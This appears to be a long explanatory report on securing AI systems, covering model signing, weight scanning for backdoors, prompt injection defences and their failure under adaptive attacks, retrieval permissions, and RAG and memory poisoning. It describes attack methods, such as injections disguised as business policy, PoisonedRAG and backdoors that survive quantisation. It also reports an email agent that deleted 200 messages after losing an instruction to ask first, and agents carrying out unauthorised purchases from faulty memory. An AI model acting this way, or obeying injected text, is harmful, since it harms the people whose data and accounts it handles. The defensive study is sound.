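In April 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool called model-signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that hubs had no way to show whether an uploaded model matched the one its creator had trained. The group's OpenSSF Model Signing specification followed in June and set a common signature format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The process has six steps:

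1. **Hash the files.** The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For very large files, the tool can hash pieces in parallel.
2. **Write a manifest.** The tool lists all the file names and hashes in one document. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could pair new weights with an old configuration and every signature would still be valid.
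3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The signature sits in a separate file, so the same method works for any model format.
4. **Bind the signature to an identity.** A company can use its own keys and certificates. Alternatively, it can use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. The developer or the training system proves its identity through a login provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The publisher then has no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
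5. **Record it in a public log.** Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log lets a company watch for releases signed in its name, including any by a rogue employee.
6. **Verify before loading.** The user's software checks the signature, checks that the signer is one the user trusts, computes every hash again and compares the results with the manifest.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group known as CoSAI, advises users to verify both after downloading a model and immediately before loading it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also recommends a deployment policy with further conditions, such as a ban on pickle files. If the invoice company keeps a list of signers it trusts, the check would work as follows:

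| What happened | Signature valid? | Signer on the list? | Hashes match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Load |
| Someone at the hub swapped the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| An impostor signed a look-alike model | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| The publisher trained on poisoned data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Load |

In May 2026 a look-alike repository copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and included a script that installed software for stealing passwords and other data. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that the attackers had inflated the figures. A user who required a signature from OpenAI would have rejected the repository, but accepting any valid signature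 would have given no protection, because an impostor can sign files too.

Account names can also change hands, as did the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues bought. If a publisher closes its account and the hub lets someone else register the name, software that fetches models by name will download from the new owner. A signature helps only if it identifies the publisher independently of the account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google built with the Kaggle hub, in which the certificate names the uploader's hub account. Anyone who takes over such an account might be able to sign as its owner. The invoice company can guard against this by recording the hashes of the version it reviewed and refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. This check would also have exposed the changed template in the GGUF campaign, where the attacker was the publisher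 and could have signed both versions.

A publisher also has to sign the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which CoSAI describes as the first major hub to sign models at scale. Kaggle's automatic signing was an experiment, though OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the specification.

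Checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study of how servers fetch models, found that operators still had to set up verification by hand. Red Hat distributes a component for Kubernetes, a common system for running server software, that can check a model before it starts, but only in workloads that an administrator has labelled. Under Anderson's rules for a reference monitor, it would have to check every model, whether or not the workload was labelled.

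Checking a model file's integrity can take a long time, which is one reason to skip it. Large models can exceed a terabyte, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing them on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage. It proposes hashing on the graphics chips that run the model and rehashing only the parts that have changed. A company that checks only at download saves time but would not notice if an intruder later replaced the file on the company's server.

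### Build provenance and bills of materials

A signature on a model shows who vouched for a particular set of bytes, but not how the signer produced them. Build provenance adds a signed statement that a particular process turned certain inputs into this model. For the invoice model, the statement might name the training script, the base model, the three data files and the server that ran the job. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a build process produces and protects such statements.

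An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software libraries. CycloneDX and SPDX are two standard formats. Like the company's records of its training data, the list helps identify which models may need retraining after someone discovers poisoning. On its own, the list is only the publisher's account, which can leave things out.

A publisher who signs a claim about an AI model becomes answerable for it, an arrangement CoSAI calls the claimant model. The claim may concern the AI model's origin or a property such as a test score. Users decide whether to trust the publisher, and a false claim gives them grounds to withdraw that trust. CoSAI expects organisations to begin with basic signatures, then link the signatures of base models to those of models derived from them, and eventually let software enforce rules about origin and training.

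Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a much longer chain of signed records. The developer signs a single hash that covers every training document, then a record of the weights that refers back to it. Further records cover any compressed copy and the deployed system, which signs each answer it gives. Someone who received a disputed answer could then trace it to a particular model and dataset. The chain would still consist of claims by the provider. For example, one record has a field for the number of suspicious documents that screening found. If the provider enters zero, the signature proves that it reported zero, but not that the screening found none.

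The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Its single author marked it as intended for the standards track, but that gives it no official standing. The version of 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October, and a second version dates from August. In October, Liu and Tsai (2026) still described the proposal as an individual draft in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

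### Copies that the original signature does not cover

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The invoice company would need to sign its own version and record which base model it started from. The same applies to quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. Volunteers and small firms often make the quantised copies that people run, and the original publisher has usually never seen these copies.

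Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but could have added a backdoor first. The best check is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded enough information to do this. All of them lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler settings, which can affect rounding.

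Better records could fix much of this. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed their other inputs and supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard type of processor. One compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06%.

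An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantises them. An honest conversion then produces a harmful copy, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same hash, so a matching hash doesn't show that the model is safe. A company therefore needs to test the quantised copy it will use, since good results from the original may not carry over.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

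Since a trusted publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, some researchers try to find backdoors by reading the weights. Earlier methods usually require running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the method before building the test cases, and the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models tested were small by current standards. One had 360 million parameters, and the other was GPT-2-medium, an older model.

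Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combined several methods in a scanner and tried it on 22 models during development. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A company relying on these labels would have had to reject all 22 models or accept a backdoored one. Tanveer therefore recommends the scanner for investigating models and does not offer it as a test for admitting them.

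Attackers can also train a model to evade a scanner. When Khilar penalised models during training for showing the statistic the scanner looks for, the scanner no longer ranked the trigger first overall. The trigger still ranked first at some point in the network in all eight of these models, but a defender who did not already know the trigger would have to work out which point to rely on.

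## Why training and filters did not stop prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

A company that has verified its model's signature and found no sign of a backdoor can still lose money if the model follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. Developers first responded with model-level defences, which rely on a model to recognise or refuse an attack. For example, they trained models to ignore such instructions or had a second model screen incoming text. These defences can stop most known attacks, but an attacker who studies them can usually get past them.

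### From typed tricks to hidden instructions

Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in 2022 and compared it to SQL injection. In many early attacks, users typed the malicious instructions themselves. In 2023, someone extracted Bing Chat's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer had written, and exposed the chatbot's codename, "Sydney" (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*).

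In the same year, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, the kind that reaches the invoice assistant through a supplier's email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. A model can often deal with a jailbreak by refusing. But the clerk who asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills has done nothing wrong, and an assistant that stops work at every suspicious email won't get the bills paid. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) therefore measures a defence by how many legitimate tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks it resists.

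### Defences that rely on a model

The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell trusted parts from untrusted ones. When a clerk asks a model about a supplier's email, prompt sandwiching repeats the clerk's request after the email, so that the model reads the request last.

Training can teach a model similar behaviour. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. Narisetty and colleagues report that existing attacks, not tailored to the defence, still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini, which has such a hierarchy. Adversarial training, used by StruQ and MetaSecAlign, instead shows the model many examples of injected instructions and rewards it for ignoring them.

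A classifier is a separate model that reads each email first and blocks those that look like attacks. Another detector, DataSentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the email. If the model fails to repeat it, the email has probably diverted it from its task. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the clerk's request with a request for a summary. A payment that appears in both runs probably came from the email, because nobody asked for one in the second run.

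### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Many of these defences had near-zero attack success rates when their designers tested them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that these tests were too easy, because they used fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks that nobody had tailored to the defence. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. An adaptive attacker writes some candidate attacks, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising and revises them. They did this in four ways:

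- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. This was the least reliable method.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes attacks and learns from a score for each one.
- **Search.** A language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks so far, in a process modelled on natural selection.
- **People.** More than 500 participants in an online competition wrote attacks by hand.

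For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work. Two of the twelve defences were meant only for jailbreaks, and both failed against at least 96% of attacks. These are the results for eight of the others:

| Defence | Type | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Above 95% |
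| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Secret test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attacks also defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

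The tests differed from one defence to another, so the table is not a ranking. The automated attacker had advantages that a stranger emailing the invoice company would lack, such as seeing a classifier's confidence score after each attempt. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and on a selected set of scenarios at least one of them succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

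Many successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, presenting the harmful action as a company policy or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate emails. He et al. trace the problem to defences that judge whether a text resembles an injection, because the attacker can always reword the text. A better test would be whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request.

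### A check on the output

Deep and colleagues compared model-level defences with a simple rule in application code. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, such as a database access ID, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach as it went. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

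All five defences that relied on the model and were tested singly eventually suffered a severe leak. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, security rules in the system prompt 49, markers around the user's text 84, an instruction hierarchy 247, and security rules at both ends of the prompt 277. None had failed completely after the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were.

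The only defence with no leaks was an output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It was tested alone and combined with the other defences, in three runs of 500 rounds for each setup. Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.3, so the remaining model-level defences had still protected all three secrets.

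The filter had a perfect record partly because the filter and the scoring both relied on exact text matches. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would have counted no leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, and their paper recommends the company's tools for verifying defences.

The experiment also tested only whether a chatbot would reveal secrets to its user, and involved no tool actions. A filter can search for a secret the developer already knows. The invoice company has no comparable list of fraudulent account numbers, so it would still need its supplier register.

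### What repeated attempts do

A low success rate can be misleading when attackers can keep trying. In November 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, with strong injection attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for rival models were as high as 92%.

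If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, where attacks always work in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the rest, repeating them would not raise the success rate.

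Even so, 63% is far too high for a system that pays invoices. An attacker who emails the assistant twice a week makes about a hundred attempts a year, although each failure gives the company a chance to notice.

### The figures in late 2026

Newer models do far better on Gray Swan's benchmark. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a slightly earlier version of the benchmark. The Google and OpenAI figures come from Anthropic's comparisons.

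The benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, so its results depend on what it contains. Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on the version with 1,130 attacks. After Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, the rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic also published results against adaptive attackers. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

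| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the weaker attacker but failed at nine in ten against the stronger one, with nothing else changed. Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and could try many times. Even with probes in place, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

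In the stronger test, a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks occurred on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none occurred on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so they may not have been typical of the attacks.

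Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but that when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt success rate to 57.1%. By September 2026, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded in Anthropic's computer-use test.

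For web browsing, Anthropic combines probes with a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. No attack on Fable 5.1 got past this combination in 110 scenarios, and one attack on its predecessor, Fable 5, did. But the red-teamers had developed those attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the combined safeguards.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). No large developer treats prompt injection as solved. OpenAI has said that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026) takes a similar view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

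### Injections on the public web

Most attackers are much less persistent than Gray Swan's. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

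Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Others were meant to make assistants promote a business or avoid the site. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google found little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers had already published.

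The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how common they were overall. A search for known phrases would miss the carefully disguised attacks that worked best for Nasr and colleagues. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attack on the invoice assistant would arrive.

### What model-level defences are still good for

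Against crude attacks like these, a classifier can prevent many incidents at little cost. Nasr and colleagues accept this use, even though they broke every classifier they tested. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone to protect a bank account, but a company that receives a thousand crude attacks still benefits from a filter that stops 990 of them.

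Model-level defences can also prevent harm that involves no forbidden action. Text on a supplier's web page might lead the assistant to recommend that supplier, or an email might cause it to give the clerk a false summary of a contract. Payment rules cannot block either, because neither involves a payment. The only automatic protection is a model that recognises the manipulation.

These defences are also improving. He et al. used attacks chosen for their variety to train two small models to reason about whether each action served the user's request. None of six automated adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was 2.92% against one model and 3.75% against the other. Human attackers might do better, as they did against the earlier defences.

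*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues for combining fixed rules with classifiers. Fixed rules alone may make an agent too limited to be useful, so developers can add classifiers to catch attacks that the rules allow. But detection will sometimes fail, and limits outside the model then determine how much damage follows. An injection that does little in a confined agent could expose a company's files if the agent has broad access to them. These limits have had much less testing against adaptive attackers than model-level defences have.

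For riskier uses, the brief describes a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to contact outsiders. The invoice assistant has all three, because it reads confidential contracts, opens suppliers' emails and can send replies. The company could let it write only to approved addresses. That would make it harder for an attacker to extract the contracts, but a clerk would have to answer any new supplier.

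## Permissions for retrieved documents and stored memory, 2023 to 2026

The invoice assistant's model was not trained on the company's contracts. When a clerk asks about one, the harness searches the company's files and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, a method called retrieval. The search determines which confidential text the model could reveal and whose writing could influence its answer. The company therefore has to control who may read documents through the assistant and who may add documents that could influence it.

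### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar vectors. The program stores the vectors and the text in an index. When the clerk asks a question, the harness converts it into a vector too, finds the few chunks whose vectors are nearest, and pastes their text into the prompt with the question.

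The indexing program usually runs under an account that can open every file, so that it can index them all. A file server would stop a clerk from opening the directors' salary file, but the index contains a copy of that file, and the search ranks chunks by how well they match the question without checking who is asking. The assistant can therefore show the clerk the file's contents, acting as a confused deputy that uses the indexer's authority on the clerk's behalf.

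Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often searches return text the user isn't permitted to see, using 300 documents divided equally among invented finance, engineering and legal departments. Users from one department asked 300 questions about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden chunk, compared with none when the check was on. The checked search also released no forbidden text in response to 90 prompt injections, because the check doesn't depend on the prompt's wording.

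The permission check has to run where nobody can skip it. If it runs on the clerk's own computer, compromised software there can call the index directly. Relying on each tool to run the check is also fragile. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that n tools working with m database tables create up to nm places to forget the check (600 for 20 tools and 30 tables), and a forgotten check produces no error. One remedy is to give the application access only to database views that already contain the filter, so that a tool that tries to bypass the filter gets no data.

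### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the search returns five chunks, each from a different document, and the clerk is allowed to read 10% of the company's documents. If permission is unrelated to relevance, filtering after the search leaves an average of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 chunks. About 59% of searches (0.9⁵) leave nothing, even though the index may hold many useful documents that the clerk is allowed to read. Fetching 50 chunks raises the average to five, but about 43% of searches still leave fewer than five.

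Permission and relevance are usually related. Accounts clerks mostly ask about accounts documents, so filtering by permission after the search removes fewer of their results. But when other departments hold many similar documents, these take up the top places and are then filtered out. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many chunks as they needed and filtered them afterwards. The share of relevant, permitted chunks in the top five fell from 100% in an index of 100 chunks to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. They recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which avoids this loss.

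Early filtering can also make a search miss permitted documents. Large indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and a search follows those links, so removing forbidden vectors can break the path to permitted ones. A separate index for each role avoids the problem but stores a shared document once for every role that may read it. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) propose a compromise called VEDA in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*. VEDA first groups the documents that exactly the same roles may read. It then copies groups into other roles' indexes up to a storage limit, and merges groups where copying would take too much space.

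If a role may read only a tenth of a merged index, the search has to consider about ten times as many candidates. VEDA therefore searches the fully permitted indexes first, and looks deeper into a mixed one only if it could contain a closer match. In tests on three datasets, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, both earlier designs.

Late filtering can also leak information. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked databases that run a query over all the data and then remove results the user may not see. PostgreSQL does this for some queries even with row-level security, its built-in permission filter. A query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, so a user who can send detailed queries can learn about hidden rows by timing the replies. By halving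 the range each time, the user can find a number between one and a million in about 20 answers. The researchers reconstructed whole hidden rows from PostgreSQL and used ranking scores to recover approximate text from two search engines. They did not test vector indexes, and Arceo and Narsing left timing attacks out of their threat model. A company should therefore find out whether its database applies the filter before or after running the query.

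A filter on the finished answer acts later still. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 defences for retrieval systems and tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped all long copying, but an attacker using three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model because it could paraphrase them.

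### Copies that outlast a permission

An index often stores its own copy of each document's permissions. If the company moves a clerk to another department on Monday and the indexer next runs on Sunday, the clerk can still search the old department's files all week. The harness should therefore check current permissions at every search. Text retrieved earlier can also stay in a conversation, so Arceo and Narsing's design checks access again at each turn.

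To save money, a harness may cache the answer to a common question and give it to the next person who asks. If a director asks first, a clerk could then receive an answer based on files that only directors may read. A safe cache records which documents each answer was based on and reuses the answer only for someone who currently has permission to read all of them.

Deleting a document's text can leave its vector behind. Unlike a hash, a vector can reveal much of the original, because a trained decoder can turn it back into approximate text. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which encryption that preserved the distances between vectors cut a decoder's score from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the original wording. Another study found that some indexes only mark vectors as deleted, so an attacker can still decode them until someone rebuilds the index. An index and its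 backups therefore need the same protection as the original documents.

Summaries also carry text to new readers. If Ann and Ben may read one contract, and Ben and Carol another, only Ben should see a summary of both:

readers(summary) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

This is Denning's rule for combining labels, applied to lists of readers. It cannot prevent every disclosure. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can infer a sensitive fact from several individually harmless documents, so a clerk might learn something restricted without opening a restricted file.

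### Permission to influence an answer

Birch, a supplier, can't read the company's contract with Alder, a competing supplier. But Birch can email the company, and if the harness indexes incoming mail, Birch's words may enter the prompt when a clerk asks about Alder. A read check would allow this because the clerk is allowed to read the email. Whether Birch should be able to affect the answer is a question of integrity, as in Biba's rules. *ContextNest* (2026) notes that the standard retrieval pipeline has no way to record who wrote a document, which version informed an answer, or whether anyone altered the document after indexing.

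In 2024 Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question by adding five texts to a collection of millions. One part of each text matched the question, so that the search would return it, and another part led the model to the false answer. The attack, called PoisonedRAG, succeeded about 90% of the time.

Defenders have since tried to catch poisoned text before indexing, during the search and while the model writes its answer. Some systems have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, which can give a provable guarantee. With five passages and a majority vote, two poisoned passages cannot outvote three good ones, but PoisonedRAG's five texts could make up all five passages. Detectors also become less reliable when attackers adapt. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, a version of PoisonedRAG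 that exploited knowledge of the system got up to about 96% of its documents past a detector.

Controls on adding documents to an index don't have to detect poisoned ones. The invoice company could let only its contracts team add to the contracts index, and keep incoming mail in a separate index that labels every chunk with its sender. It could quarantine new documents until a reviewer approves them. The harness could then answer questions about contract terms using only the contracts index, and count five emails from one sender as one source. An employee could still copy a false document into the contracts index, so reviewers need to see where each document came from.

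### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal this data by sending one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes several boundaries that failed or were missing:

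- **Between outside and inside text.** Copilot put the outsider's email in the same prompt as confidential documents, and instructions in the email could direct the model to those documents.
- **At the injection filter.** A classifier missed the email because its instructions read as if they were for a human recipient.
- **At the links.** Copilot removed links to outside sites but did not recognise every way of writing them.
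- **At the browser.** The list of sites from which the page could load images included Microsoft services that would pass a request, and the stolen data in it, to an outside server.

Checking read permissions would not have helped, because Copilot was searching on behalf of an employee who was entitled to see the stolen material. Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*) and fixed the flaw on its own servers (TechRadar, *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*). It said that no customers were affected. Willison (2025) counted about a dozen products with earlier versions of the same weakness. Repairing a link filter blocks one route for leaking data, but another product may have a different one.

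Companies can forbid Copilot to process emails and files labelled confidential, even when the user has permission to read them. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using such emails despite this rule, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

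Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The rule limiting what Copilot could process still failed, and a user might have pasted Copilot's answer into a message to someone else. The check worked in other folders but missed two that any test of an email rule should include, so it violated complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked.

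### Who may write to memory

An agent writes its own memory index, so hostile text can get in without anyone uploading a document. One early attack used ordinary queries and reportedly succeeded in planting its memories more than 95% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the tests of this attack largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) treats attacks as impractical if they require access to the agent or its memory, and instead studies poisoned content that arrives through tools.

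ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security firm Forcepoint demonstrated this attack on a travel assistant. The assistant read hidden text on a web page, stored it as a useful fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel company. Because the text stayed in memory, it could affect the assistant's answers months later, whereas an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session.

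*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's goal. A defence that sanitises memory reduced the overall rate to 27%, with 8% for the simplest attacks and 37% for the hardest. Some of the more complex attacks spread the poison over several records that each look plausible, so inspecting records one at a time may miss it. Forcepoint recommends scoring each new memory for risk and quarantining the risky ones, which would have the same weakness.

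A stricter rule would limit what a memory can do, however harmless it looks. The invoice assistant could store "Birch's email of 3 March gave a new account number", with the email as its source, but never "Birch's account number has changed". The payment tool would ignore both kinds of memory and take the account number from the supplier register.

Memory needs read permissions too when several people share an agent. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) labels each memory with a list of the people present when the agent recorded it. The harness puts the memory into a prompt only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. If it can't identify someone, it uses only public memories. A summary's list includes only the people on every source memory's list, unless the harness can keep the parts separate.

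In 10,000 computer-generated histories, none of the 200,000 prompts built under these rules contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82% of prompts from a search without permissions. The labelled search also found 97% of the relevant memories that the audience could see, compared with 67% for the search without permissions, because other people's facts no longer took up the top five places. Filtering the results after the search did equally well, but the test fetched 20 results and had at most eight distracting facts, so enough permitted results always remained.

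### When a summary replaces the user's words

When a long conversation fills the space a model has for its prompt, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier messages with a model-written summary. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite a February 2026 case in which, during compaction, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that it had only been asked to review.

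The researchers tested whether memory preserves permissions when there is no attacker. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. A later database entry lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model writing the memory mistakes this for permission to buy refreshments. A second model, which sees only the memory, then places the order. These are average results for purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks:

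| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in stages | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in stages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt every three stages | 4.3% | 96.0% |

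When a structured memory wrongly showed a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Rebuilding the memory from the full history corrected many errors, but later updates could bring them back. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

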